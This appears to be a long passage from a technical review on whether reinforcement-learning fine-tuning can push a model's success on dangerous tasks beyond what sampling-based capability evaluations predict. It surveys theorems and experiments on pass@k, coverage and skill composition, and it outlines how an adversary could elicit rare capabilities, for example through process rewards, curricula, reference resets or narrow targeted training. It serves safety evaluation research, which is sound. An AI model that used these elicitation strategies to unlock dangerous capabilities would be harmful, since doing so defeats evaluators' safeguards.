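Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, proved a lower bound on the computation that training needs. The bound applies to any algorithm that can sample from the base model or tuned versions of it and can use a checker to score answers. The tuned versions are linear softmax models, in which training can only reweight the base model's answers according to a linear function of fixed features. This resembles training only the last layer of a network.

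The coverage coefficient, C, is the largest ratio of an answer's probability under the ideal tuned model to its probability under the base model. The ideal model maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. If there is a single good answer and the ideal model nearly always gives it, C is about 1/p, where p is the base model's probability of giving that answer.

According to the theorem, on some tasks any such algorithm must either have at least an eighth of all possible answers checked or draw a number of samples on the order of the smallest of three quantities: C, a number exponential in 1/β, and a number exponential in β²d, where d is the number of features. The proof uses tasks with one good answer hidden among a great many. The algorithm can search blindly through the possible settings of the model, which takes time exponential in d, or it can sample from the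 base model about C times to find the answer.

This gives some support to the budget version of the sampling bound, since in such cases every training method needs about 1/p samples. But the lower bound is a worst-case result, so it only proves that some tasks are this hard. It can't show that a particular dangerous task is hard for every method, which is what an evaluator needs to know. The theorem also assumes that the algorithm gets no demonstrations, which would reveal the hidden answer immediately.

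Foster and colleagues describe an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs more sampled answers as C grows but not more checked answers. It samples many answers from the base model and sends only the informative ones to the checker. In this linear setting, at least, an adversary can make up for limited grading by sampling more, so slow or expensive grading, such as an expert's reading or a laboratory test, may not keep them from finding rare successes.

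### The base model barrier

In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) ask how the number of graded attempts depends on the starting model. They too study linear models, with one trainable layer on top of frozen features. Each prompt has exactly one correct answer, a sequence of L tokens from a vocabulary of size V.

They also assume that some setting of the trainable layer scores the correct next token at least γ higher than any other token whenever the earlier tokens are correct. A larger margin γ makes the task easier to learn.

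Suppose the base model gives the correct answer with probability α. A version of policy gradient, the family of methods that includes GRPO, can then raise the success rate to 1 − ε with about

(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

graded attempts, leaving out logarithmic factors. When successes are rare, the 1/α term dominates, so an answer that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many attempts. The exploration arithmetic gave the same pattern, but the theorem goes further by guaranteeing that training then succeeds.

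Learning an answer from outcome rewards can take a number of attempts exponential in its length L when the base model's success rate α is close to V^(−L), the success rate of guessing every token at random from a vocabulary of size V. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove a matching lower bound for any method that learns from outcome rewards and samples of the base model, so a better algorithm would not help in the worst case.

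More pretraining isn't an easy way around the barrier either. In the worst case, any pretraining method needs a certain number of labelled examples before the model's success rate on the hardest prompts is better than blind guessing. With slightly more examples, ordinary pretraining alone solves most of those prompts, so outcome rewards can add little.

With process rewards, where a checker can confirm after each token that the answer is still correct, the worst-case number of checks falls from about V^L / γ² to about V × L / γ², again plus a term for the desired accuracy. For a vocabulary of 32 and an answer of 128 tokens, V^L is about 5 × 10^192, while V × L is 4,096.

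A synthetic experiment at this size used 32 types of prompt. On four of them, the pretrained model's chance of a correct answer was below one in a trillion. Training with outcome rewards for 4,000 steps of 1,024 attempts each left the success rate on those four at zero. Training with process rewards raised the model's average success rate on them.

Sampling alone explains the failure with outcome rewards. The run made about half a million attempts at the four hard types combined, so its expected number of successes was below one millionth. The experiment illustrates the barrier well but provides little evidence about tasks with a p of one in 10,000, whose success rate an evaluator with a modest sampling budget could also record as zero.

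A second experiment tested a real model, Qwen3-8B, and its base version on 500 competition mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning and other post-training had raised the success rate on many problems, but neither version solved the hardest ones in 64 attempts per problem. That result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1 in 22, and the sampling settings also discarded unlikely tokens. The experiment is therefore much weaker evidence that training cannot get past the barrier.

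Several of the theorem's assumptions tend to make its result on outcome rewards pessimistic. Real tasks often have many acceptable answers, whose probabilities add up, and real training changes the features that the theorem holds fixed. But the result on process rewards is optimistic because it assumes a checker that never errs. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu leave open how to learn such a checker efficiently.

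They also contrast their lower bound with a theorem by Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, which shows that outcome labels on complete answers can be enough data to learn a reward model efficiently. The two results are compatible because finding a high-scoring answer can still be slow even with enough information to score answers well.

### When training loses a skill the model had

A training method can also fail on a task that the starting model often solves. Huang and colleagues measure coverage by the average number of samples needed to get one best answer. They construct a single-prompt example in which the base model's average is at most six.

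They then apply REINFORCE, the basic method GRPO is based on, with exact gradients, so sampling noise has no effect. The average reward rises steadily, but the probability of the best answer first falls to an exponentially small value. They call this coverage collapse. Training then needs exponentially many steps to recover, although best-of-N sampling from the base model would have found the answer in a few draws.

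A KL penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point does not prevent the collapse, because any penalty weak enough to allow a near-optimal reward also allows the best answer's probability to drop.

The example depends on partial credit. If an adversary trains on a single prompt and rewards only complete success, the average reward equals the success probability, so one can't rise while the other falls. Training on many prompts might still allow this, because gains on easy prompts could raise the average reward while the model gets worse at a hard one.

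Huang and colleagues propose reference resets as a remedy. The training method applies a strong KL penalty, but every so often it replaces the reference model with the latest version of the model being trained. Each stage stays close to the one before, while the total distance from the original model can grow as large as the task requires.

In the simplest case, with a right-or-wrong reward and perfect optimisation, each stage of training multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor. If the factor is e (about 2.7), ten stages raise the success rate from 0.1% to about 96%, though no stage moves the model by a KL divergence of more than about 0.12 nats. A KL limit that applies separately to each stage therefore doesn't limit the success rate an adversary can reach by adding stages.

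For linear softmax models that answer in one go, Huang and colleagues prove that several methods with resets reach near-optimal reward. The number of samples these methods need is roughly proportional to the average number the base model takes to produce a best answer. The collapse occurs in a specially built worst case and may not occur in ordinary training runs, but it is still a reason for caution about red-team results. If a developer fine-tunes a model and its skill at a dangerous task doesn't improve, the cause may be the training algorithm, and an adversary with a better one could succeed from the same starting model.

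### Twenty easy steps

Suppose a task has twenty steps, the model gets each step right half the time, and one mistake ruins the attempt. The chance of completing the task is 0.5^20, or about one in a million. An evaluator who samples the task 1,024 times has about a 0.1% chance of seeing a success.

With outcome rewards alone, the illustrative run of 1.6 million attempts would produce between one and two successes on average, with about a 21% chance of none. But half the attempts at any single step succeed, so each step on its own is easy to train.

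The process-reward method of Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu exploits this by building an answer piece by piece. The model tries the first step until the checker approves, keeps that step, and goes on to the second. At two tries per step on average, it takes about 40 tries at single steps to assemble one complete solution. Training on such solutions then raises the success rate of each step, and small improvements compound:

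| Success rate per step | Success rate on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 1 in a million |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

The starting model's pass@1000 on this task is about 0.1%. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, less than double its starting value, the tuned model succeeds in 36% of single attempts. That is more than 350 times the limit that the sampling bound would set at k = 1,000.

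Foster and colleagues describe the same gap in general terms. For an answer with H steps, the coverage coefficient can be at most 2 for each step but at least 2^H for the whole answer. They prove that if an algorithm can restart from partial answers, its running time can depend on the smaller, per-step coefficient.

The algorithm estimates how promising a partial answer is from final rewards, so it doesn't need process rewards. It can do this because it assumes that the ideal tuned model has a simple linear form at every step. The paper presents the result as a proof of concept, since the running time depends heavily on other quantities.

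The twenty-step example is also simplified, because its steps are independent and the model never corrects a mistake. Experiments on composed skills test whether real models combine separately learned steps this neatly.

The example also assumes that every step is equally hard. A task with nineteen certain steps and one step that succeeds once in a million tries has almost the same p, but checking each step hardly helps, because the model still needs about a million tries to get the hard step right once. An evaluator who records only whether the whole task succeeded will see only failures in both cases, and can't tell which task an adversary could train with 40 tries and which would take a million.

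## Comparisons of models before and after reinforcement learning

Researchers sample many answers to the same tasks from a model before and after outcome-reward reinforcement learning, and compare which tasks each version solves. They test real models because an evaluator can't determine from theorems how trainable a real task is.

### Curves that cross

Yue and colleagues ran the comparison that most of the later debate refers to. For mathematics, they used base models from two families, Meta's Llama-3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion). Most of the tuned versions came from an open project that had applied GRPO directly to these base models, using problems from GSM8K and MATH and rewarding only correct final answers. They tested each base model and its tuned version on six mathematics benchmarks, and ran smaller comparisons on programming and on questions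 about images.

Both models in a pair got the same prompt and sampling settings, including a top-p threshold of 0.95. The largest k was 128 on most of the mathematics benchmarks and 1,024 on the two smallest, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

The tuned models did better in single attempts. As the number of samples, k, grew, the starting models caught up, usually within tens or hundreds of samples, and then moved ahead. On Minerva, which includes many physics questions, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led its tuned version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Two other tuned models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, were chosen for their strong results on AIME. They began nearly 30 points ahead on that benchmark, but their starting models still overtook them.

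The starting and tuned models appear to solve similar sets of questions. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 23 of the 30 questions at least once, and its tuned version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the tuned model solved one that its starting model had missed, but failed to solve four that the starting model had solved.

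To see how this develops during training, Yue and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves on 2,000 olympiad-style problems and held back 821 others for testing:

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
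| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the training problems, pass@1 rose from 9.9% before reinforcement learning to 42.5% after it, more than a fourfold increase. The paper's main text gives the starting figure as 26.1%, but that was the rate at step 150. Pass@256 fell by about three points.

The starting model overtakes the tuned models at large k less consistently than the paper's summary suggests. Of six models tuned from the same starting model with different algorithms, three matched or slightly exceeded its pass@256 on the test problems. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, all six exceeded it at k = 256.

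### The gap between one attempt and 256

The sampling efficiency gap, as Yue and colleagues call it, is a more useful number for the sampling bound. It is the starting model's pass@256 minus the tuned model's pass@1. On the test problems, the starting model solved 69.1% within 256 attempts, while the six tuned models solved between 23.8% and 28.1% in one attempt, so the gap was over 40 percentage points for every algorithm.

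Yue and colleagues interpret this gap as a sign that current algorithms are far from making full use of the starting model. An evaluator can also treat it as a safety margin, because the benchmark version of the bound at k = 256 held by 40 points. That conclusion doesn't require the curves to cross, so it applies equally to the Reinforce++ algorithm, whose tuned model was still slightly ahead at k = 256.

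The starting model might have scored even higher with worked examples in its prompt.

The margin varies a lot, though. On MATH500 it was only 21 to 23 points. On the training problems it shrank from 57 points before training to 25 points at step 450, and pass@1 was still climbing by about 9 points every 150 steps, with no sign of where it would have stopped. An adversary would train on tasks as close as possible to the one they care about, so the figures for the training problems are arguably more relevant.

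### What perplexity can show

Yue and colleagues made a stronger claim as well, that all the reasoning in the tuned models' answers was already present in the starting model. Part of their evidence is perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a model. For an answer of T tokens it is

exp(−(1/T) Σ ln P(token t | question and earlier tokens)),

where the sum runs over all T tokens. A model that gave every token probability 1 would have a perplexity of 1, and higher values mean a less predictable text.

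Researchers picked two AIME problems at random and sampled 16 answers to each from a starting model and 16 from the version tuned with reinforcement learning. The tuned model's answers had about the same perplexity under the starting model as the starting model's own most predictable answers. The researchers concluded that the starting model was likely to produce such answers itself.

Two problems is a very small sample. A more serious weakness is that perplexity averages over tokens, so it can hide one improbable step in a long answer. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on a single token that the starting model would choose once in a million tries. That token adds only 0.014 to the average negative log-probability, which raises the perplexity by about 1.4%, yet it makes the solution practically impossible to sample. A tuned model can also lower the perplexity of its answers by repeating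 parts of the question, which any model predicts easily.

The perplexity result therefore shows that tuned answers are written in a style to which the starting model assigns high probability. It is weak evidence about how often the starting model would reach the same solution, and counting successes in the starting model's samples measures that more directly.

### Longer training

Critics also pointed out that the models were small and the training runs short. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change the result. Researchers at NVIDIA suspected that earlier experiments had covered only one domain and stopped before real exploration began. In a project called ProRL ("prolonged reinforcement learning"), they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and on more kinds of task. They periodically reset the reference model for the KL penalty, the remedy that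 Huang and colleagues later analysed.

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with ProRL, later sorted 3,404 questions by whether the starting model, the tuned model, both or neither solved them at least once. It used up to 8,192 samples per mathematics question and 2,048 for most others.

ProRL's first released model solved 36 questions that its starting model had missed, and missed 163 that the starting model had solved. A second version, with more training, gained 48 and lost 175. Of those 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics.

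Chance accounts for some of this switching. If both models solve a question once in 8,192 attempts on average, there is a 47% chance that exactly one of them will solve it when each is sampled 8,192 times. But chance should produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain a ratio of nearly four to one.

On three puzzles in Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated tasks, the model tuned with ProRL stayed ahead of the original model up to the largest k tested. One was BoxNet, in which the model plans how to move boxes to their targets. On a hard graph-colouring task, training raised single-attempt success from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% at k = 2,048.

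Part of ProRL's apparent advantage on these puzzles came from formatting. ProRL had trained on Reasoning Gym data and learned the answer format the grader accepted, whereas the starting model often wrote correct answers in a form the grader rejected. Wu and colleagues rewrote the prompts and made the grader less strict before counting, and the three lasting gains remained after these changes.

More training did not reliably help in their other experiments. In another 1.5-billion-parameter run of 300 steps, the number of olympiad problems the model had gained fell from 13 at step 30 to 5 at the end, and the number it had lost rose from 22 to 61. Model size also made little difference within the range they tested. For example, one 14-billion-parameter model gained 8 questions and lost 23.

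These results are consistent with the sampling bound, but the gains don't test it very well. Wu and colleagues count a question as gained if the tuned model solves it at least once in thousands of attempts, whereas the bound concerns its success on a single attempt.

### Lost diversity

A tuned model may fall behind at large k because its answers have become too similar, even if its best reasoning has improved. If it uses one good method every time, its thousandth attempt adds little, whereas a weaker but more varied model keeps finding new approaches.

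Yue and colleagues raised the tuned model's temperature until its output had the same entropy as the starting model's. Entropy measures randomness and is higher when a model spreads probability over more options. On AMC 2023, matching the entropy meant raising the temperature from 0.6 to 0.9. The tuned model's pass@k improved slightly, but the starting model stayed ahead at large k. Training with 32 attempts per problem instead of 8 also raised pass@128 without closing the gap, although that run stopped at 220 steps.

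Matching randomness in this way may not restore variety in the final answers. Wu and colleagues measured entropy separately for single tokens and for final answers. With ProRL, average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52, while final-answer entropy fell by about half, from 1.30 to 0.66. The tuned model varied its wording more but concentrated on fewer answers. So the temperature test doesn't rule out lost diversity as the main reason for the crossing.

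This dispute matters for whether training destroys skills, but much less for the sampling bound, which uses only the tuned model's single-attempt success rate. An adversary who wants one reliable method has little reason to mind losing the others. Diversity would matter to them mainly if they planned further training, because reinforcement learning can't improve a model that always makes the same mistake.

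### Counting only sound reasoning

Another objection is that the starting model's many-sample successes are partly luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, by researchers at Microsoft and several universities, compares DAPO-32B with its starting model, Qwen2.5-32B. It uses the stricter CoT-Pass@K measure, with several automatic judgements of each solution's reasoning.

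The starting model caught up with the tuned model on ordinary pass@k, as before. On the stricter measure, the tuned model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The two models differed little on MATH500 and AMC 2023, where the starting model needed few samples to find valid solutions, and the tuned model showed no gain on Minerva. The researchers attributed the Minerva result to a mismatch with DAPO's training problems, which were purely mathematical and had whole-number answers.

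They also gave a mathematical reason why rewarding only final answers should favour sound reasoning. Let s be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning leads to a right answer, and β the chance that unsound reasoning does. GRPO scores each attempt by how far its reward exceeds the group's average and divides by the standard deviation σ. In a large group, the average score is

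(1 − s)(α − β) / σ for sound reasoning and −s(α − β) / σ for unsound reasoning.

Training pushes towards sound reasoning as long as sound attempts reach the correct answer more often (with probability α) than unsound ones (with probability β). For example, if a share s = 10% of attempts are sound, α = 90% and β = 20%, the average advantage is 0.63/σ for sound attempts and −0.07/σ for unsound ones, where σ is the standard deviation of rewards in the group. This result assumes groups large enough to contain both kinds of attempt. If only one attempt in 100,000 is sound, a group of 16 will almost never include one, and training will mostly reinforce lucky guesses.

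The comparison depends on judge models, which the later audit found unreliable at spotting errors. Even if the results are right, the tuned model's lead at every k doesn't violate the sampling bound. The results would mean that the starting model's real pass@k is lower than it looked, so the bound should be lower too, and some of the 40-point margin may come from lucky guesses.

### Gains and losses on different tasks

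Cheng and colleagues (October 2026) found that the same kind of training can move pass@1024 in either direction. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems, and trained a second Qwen version on the same problems plus 5,000 programming ones. Each run made about 1.6 million attempts. They then drew 1,024 samples per question on six benchmarks. These are some of the results:

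| Starting model, training data and benchmark | Start pass@1 | Start pass@16 | Start pass@1024 | Tuned pass@1 | Tuned pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, maths, AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 51.4% | 90.0% | 33.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen, maths, AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 33.2% | 76.7% | 24.0% | 83.3% |
| Gemma, maths, AIME 2025 | 18.1% | 36.2% | 66.7% | 20.5% | 60.0% |
| Qwen, maths, BoxNet | 3.8% | 17.9% | 34.0% | 9.9% | 51.0% |
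| Gemma, maths, BoxNet | 9.1% | 12.8% | 16.0% | 7.3% | 30.0% |
| Qwen, maths and code, CodeContests | 19.7% | 42.7% | 63.1% | 31.6% | 60.5% |

Each of the three AIME changes is a net difference of two questions out of 30, which is too small to mean much. For the two Qwen rows, Cheng and colleagues calculated that a difference at least this large would arise by chance half the time (p = 0.5). The BoxNet gains are larger, at 17 and 14 tasks out of 100.

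On CodeContests, the version trained on mathematics and programming solved 12 problems that the starting model had missed and failed on 22 that the starting model had solved, a small net loss of 10. On one of those 22, the starting model had succeeded in 375 of 1,024 samples, but the tuned model never succeeded because every program it wrote exceeded the time limit.

The benchmark version of the bound held for all 18 combinations of tuned model and benchmark in this experiment: the tuned model's single-attempt average never exceeded the starting model's pass@16. Gemma's single-attempt average on BoxNet fell after tuning.

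But the single-task version of the bound fails for Gemma on a BoxNet task with three boxes to deliver. The starting model succeeded in none of 1,024 attempts, while the tuned model succeeded in 749 (73%). Cheng and colleagues compared one answer from each model. Both plans were correctly formatted, but the starting model's plan delivered only one of the boxes.

The range of k for which this task violates the bound depends on the starting model's true success rate. With a 95% upper limit of 0.29% on that rate, the bound fails for any k up to about 400. Correcting for the fact that this task stood out among 100 lowers that to about 150. The results are inconclusive at k = 1,024, because it would have taken about 2,300 failures in a row to put the starting model's pass@1024 below 73%.

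The model trained only on mathematics problems and never attempted a BoxNet task during training, so the whole improvement came from transfer. An exploration budget based on how many times an adversary can attempt the dangerous task would not have accounted for any of it.

### Why coverage can go either way

To explain these mixed results, Cheng and colleagues compared the methods Qwen used before and after mathematics training. They collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from both versions and had a language model group the answers by method. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the tuned model's answers used a method that did not appear among the starting model's 16. This does not prove that training produced new methods, since 16 samples have a 44% chance of missing a method that the starting model uses 5% of the time.

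In one mathematical model, a language model answers a problem by picking a strategy from a fixed library and then carrying it out. Reinforcement learning makes strategies that worked on the training problems more likely, and this change carries over to other tasks to the extent that the language model represents them as similar to the training problems.

In the limit of a very weak KL penalty, the tuned model behaves on a new task like the starting model restricted to the strategies that training favours most. If the model always carries out a valid strategy correctly, its new success rate is

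q = P(favoured and valid) / P(favoured),

where both probabilities come from the starting model. If training favours only strategies that don't work on the new task, q is zero and the model has lost a skill. If the favoured strategies include a rare one that works, q can be much larger than p.

Cheng and colleagues use this to derive sufficient conditions for pass@N to fall or rise. For example, pass@1024 falls by more than 10 points if training removes every valid strategy on at least 20% of tasks and the starting model's success rate was at most 0.29% on no more than 5% of tasks. It rises by more than 5 points if the starting success rate was at most 0.024% on at least 20% of tasks and the tuned model's rate is at most 0.29% on no more than 5%. The outcome therefore depends on the tasks with success rates near 1/N.

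The explanation is plausible and fits the pattern of gains on BoxNet, where Qwen and Gemma had low initial coverage. But it is still mostly an interpretation, because nobody has measured the quantities in the formula for these models.

Showing that reinforcement learning only sharpens a model, by reweighting strategies it already has, would not by itself make pass@k a reliable upper bound on success after training at any practical k. Suppose the strategies that training favours have a combined starting probability of 1 in 100,000, and valid strategies account for half of that. The success rate before training, p, is then 1 in 200,000, and pass@1000 is about 0.5%. If training moves all the probability onto the favoured strategies and keeps their relative proportions, the success rate after training, q, is 50%.

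### Problems hard enough to test the bound

Most of the benchmarks in this debate are too easy to test the bound seriously. Wu and colleagues measured a pass@8192 of 99.6% on MATH500 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model that ProRL started from. A trained model has almost no room to score higher than that, so the benchmark version of the bound would almost certainly hold whatever training did.

In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark to avoid this problem. They started with 53,682 competition problems and kept those with whole-number answers that a program could check reliably. They dropped every problem that a 7-billion-parameter model solved within 16 attempts and kept a random sample of the rest. To filter out wrong answer keys, they kept only problems for which one of two stronger models reproduced the listed answer. They also removed problems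 that overlapped with standard test sets, which left 184.

They then drew 1,024 samples per problem from each of 21 small open models. For 181 of the problems, at least one model failed on every sample, and for 41, all eleven models they classed as starting points did. The topics are ordinary school mathematics, and the median difficulty for humans was only about 4 out of 10.

One study measured the share of problems left unsolved by a starting model that its tuned version solved at least once in 1,024 samples. ProRL's two versions solved 7.8% and 9.6% of 115 such problems, and another 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 5.2%. The best reinforcement-learning result was 21% of 99 problems, from Skywork-OR1-7B, whose training was designed to encourage exploration. Two models trained on a stronger teacher model's solutions reached 59% and 66%.

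Even the low figures of 5% to 10% may overstate the effect of reinforcement learning, because some of these successes could be luck. If the starting model has a 1 in 1,024 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 37% chance of failing every time in 1,024 samples, and a 63% chance of solving the problem at least once in a second batch of the same size. Mayilvahanan and colleagues advise users to sample the starting model again before training, which would measure this effect, but their results table does not include a second batch.

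The benchmark includes solvable problems on which the starting model has a very low measured pass@k, which are needed to test the bound. However, the published results give only pass@1024 for the tuned models, which counts a problem solved in 1 of 1,024 attempts the same as one solved in 700. Only the second would challenge the bound. Reporting each tuned model's success rate on each problem would have distinguished these cases without further sampling.

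### Nobody was trying to break the bound

All these researchers used models trained, by themselves or others, to raise average accuracy over a broad set of problems. Cheng and colleagues' mathematics runs made 1.6 million attempts at 48,000 problems, or about 34 per problem. Yue and colleagues' longest run made about 230 per problem. An evaluator who samples a task 1,024 times explores it more thoroughly than these runs explored any of their training problems.

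An adversary with one task in mind could instead put most of the attempts into that task and close variants of it, start with easier versions, or reward partial progress. They would also keep the best of many runs, whereas a researcher comparing algorithms reports a typical one. An average margin of 40 points after ordinary training is therefore good evidence about ordinary training, but it does not limit what such an adversary could achieve.

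Counterexamples carry over much better to deliberate elicitation. Mathematics training accidentally raised a model's successes on a box-moving task from 0 to 749 in 1,024 attempts, so an adversary could presumably achieve a similar gain on purpose, at least on some tasks.

Most of these experiments use Qwen models. Alibaba has not published the models' training data, which may include the AIME 2024 questions. So when a tuned model solves a problem that its starting model missed in 1,024 attempts, outside researchers can't tell whether it has learned a skill or recovered one that it rarely used.

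## Experiments that control which skills the starting model has

Some researchers invent a task that is very unlikely to appear in pretraining data and teach a small model its component skills, so that they can tell a new skill from one the model already had but rarely showed. They sample the model many times on problems that combine those skills, train it with reinforcement learning, and test it again on new problems. Because they control which skills the model starts with, they can change one part of the setup and see whether training still works.

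### Two operations on five digits

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, ran a very small experiment of this kind. The task has two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit and drops any carry. Starting from 47291, F followed by G gives 02914, while G followed by F gives 72917. Each problem needs a sequence of two to four operations that includes both F and G. A program checks every intermediate string and the final one, and the model earns a reward only if all are right.

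Qu used supervised fine-tuning to make six versions of each of three open models, which had between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters. One version learned only F, and another learned F and G separately. From each of these, Qu made two more versions by adding 100 or 300 examples of mixed sequences.

Each of the 18 versions attempted 150 held-out problems 64 times. Qu then trained all of them with the same 150 updates of GRPO, repeating each run with three random seeds. The table shows the starting model's pass@64 on the left of each arrow and the tuned model's single-attempt success rate on the right, since these are the numbers that the sampling bound compares:

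| Taught before reinforcement learning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 mixed sequences | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 mixed sequences | 3.3% → 17.2% | 2.0% → 23.4% | 9.3% → 39.9% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 mixed sequences | 18.0% → 45.2% | 63.3% → 97.9% | 7.3% → 31.1% |
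| F and G, then 300 mixed sequences | 89.3% → 98.8% | 98.7% → 98.9% | 53.3% → 86.8% |

Eight of the 18 versions never improved. In the other ten, the tuned model's single-attempt rate was higher than the starting model's pass@64, though in one case by only 0.2 points. The benchmark version of the bound at k = 64 therefore held only where training produced no improvement. It would hold in some of the other cases with a larger k, but the results still differ sharply from those of ordinary mathematics training, where the bound at k = 256 often held by 40 points. One likely reason is that Qu trained on the same narrow type of problem as the test, as an adversary would.

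The row where models learned F and G separately is the most informative. All three models could perform either operation alone almost perfectly, but none solved a mixed problem in 9,600 attempts. After identical training, the two Qwen models were still at zero and Gemma had reached 47.6%. Gemma's pass@64 after training was 50.0%, so it had become nearly perfect on about half of the problems (counting each seed separately) and never solved the rest.

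### Six prompts out of 2,000

Qu checked Gemma's training logs to find out why it was different. Before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 samples, so GRPO had some successes to reinforce.

If each of the six prompts produced one success, the success rate was about 1 in 21,000. At that rate, 9,600 attempts would all fail about 64% of the time. The starting model could therefore have had no successes on the held-out problems because it made too few attempts, even if those problems were no harder than the training prompts. If every held-out problem had a success rate of 1 in 21,000, the starting model would need roughly 14,000 attempts per problem to match the tuned model's success rate with one attempt.

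Testers who sample only the target tasks can miss successes like these. Here, six solved prompts out of 2,000 probably made the difference between 0% and 47.6%, although so few would look negligible in a report on a model's abilities. An adversary chooses the training prompts, and training can start if a few of them occasionally earn a reward. A more useful test would therefore sample a large pool of related tasks, including easier ones, and count successes across the whole pool.

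Qu gives this count only for Gemma. The two Qwen models may have had no successes on the training prompts, or one or two that did not lead to more during training.

### Testing the parts and the whole

Qu proposes measuring full-solution support and atomic primitive coverage before training. Full-solution support is how often the model produces a complete correct solution, which an evaluator estimates by pass@k at the largest feasible k. Atomic primitive coverage is how well the model carries out the component skills. To measure it, the evaluator splits a correct solution into steps, gives the model the correct intermediate state for each step, and asks for only that step. If q_j is the success rate on step j, the coverage of the task is the smallest q_j, because one unreliable step can ruin the solution.

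If the model succeeds often on both the whole task and its parts, reinforcement learning should be able to make its existing solutions more frequent. If it can do the parts but almost never the whole, it needs some way to reach its first complete solutions, such as easier problems or rewards for partial progress. If it can't do the parts either, it probably needs to be taught those first. Success on the whole task but failure on the parts suggests a faulty test, perhaps because the model uses a different method from the one the evaluator had in mind.

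The handoff curve shows where a model gets stuck. The evaluator supplies the first t steps of a correct solution and measures how often the model finishes it. If the success rate jumps when the evaluator includes the third step, that step is a likely bottleneck.

In Qu's experiment, the component scores predicted little about which models would improve. All three models that had learned F and G separately had near-perfect scores on both, yet only one improved. The models that had learned F and then seen 300 mixed sequences scored between 0% and 1% on G alone, but they sometimes used G correctly inside complete solutions, and training raised them to between 17% and 40%. An evaluator relying on the component test would have concluded that these models lacked a necessary skill.

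Qu accepts that the experiment does not show that component scores add anything to a measurement of complete solutions. High scores may still be a useful warning in a test protocol, but low ones don't show that a model is safe to train.

### Composing functions the model already knows

Qu's task follows an earlier, larger experiment by Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings, for example by removing vowels or repeated letters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the code of each function and collected the model's correct worked answers. They then fine-tuned the model on those answers with the code removed from the prompt, so that it had to remember what each function did.

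The functions were divided into two sets for the reinforcement learning stage. The model trained on combinations from one set and was tested on combinations from the other. It was rewarded only for a correct final string.

Training on pairs of functions raised accuracy on chains of three from 5% to about 30%, and on chains of four from 1% to 15%, although the model had never trained on chains that long. When the model trained on single functions instead, its accuracy reached about 90% on those but stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on longer chains.

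The training method mattered as much as the data. Yuan and colleagues also used the same pairs for rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate its own correct attempts. The resulting model scored 15% on pairs and at most 2.6% on chains of three, compared with 64% and 27% for reinforcement learning. A red team that tried only rejection fine-tuning could easily have concluded that nobody could elicit the skill from this model.

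The improvement carried over to Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning on strings alone, a model that had already learned to combine two numbers improved from about 17% to 35% on three-number puzzles. A model without that basic Countdown training failed completely.

Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons found little more than sharpening, in which training makes already common solutions more common, because the starting models already did well when given many attempts, so training gave them little pressure to learn anything new. On chains of five functions, their tuned model's lead over the starting model grew from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 points at around 1,000 attempts. This is decent evidence that training did more than sharpen the model's existing behavior.

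The rise from 5% to 30% is weaker evidence against the sampling bound because it is only sixfold. If the starting model had a 5% chance of solving each problem, its pass@8 would be 34%, which is higher than the tuned model's 30% in one attempt.

*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports a similar result from an even more controlled setting, an artificial grammar in which the researchers knew the whole pretraining distribution. A model trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for the final answer, solved held-out problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more samples. Rejection fine-tuning improved performance early, but the gains then levelled off.

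### When the parts are not enough

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) used supervised training to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct arithmetic on eleven abstract symbols. The model learned to work out the result of a calculation and to work backwards from a result to an unknown input. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to chains of three to five such problems, where each answer feeds into the next. Accuracy on these chains rose substantially if the supervised training had included some two-part chains. If it had included only separate problems, accuracy did not improve, even though the model had the individual skills.

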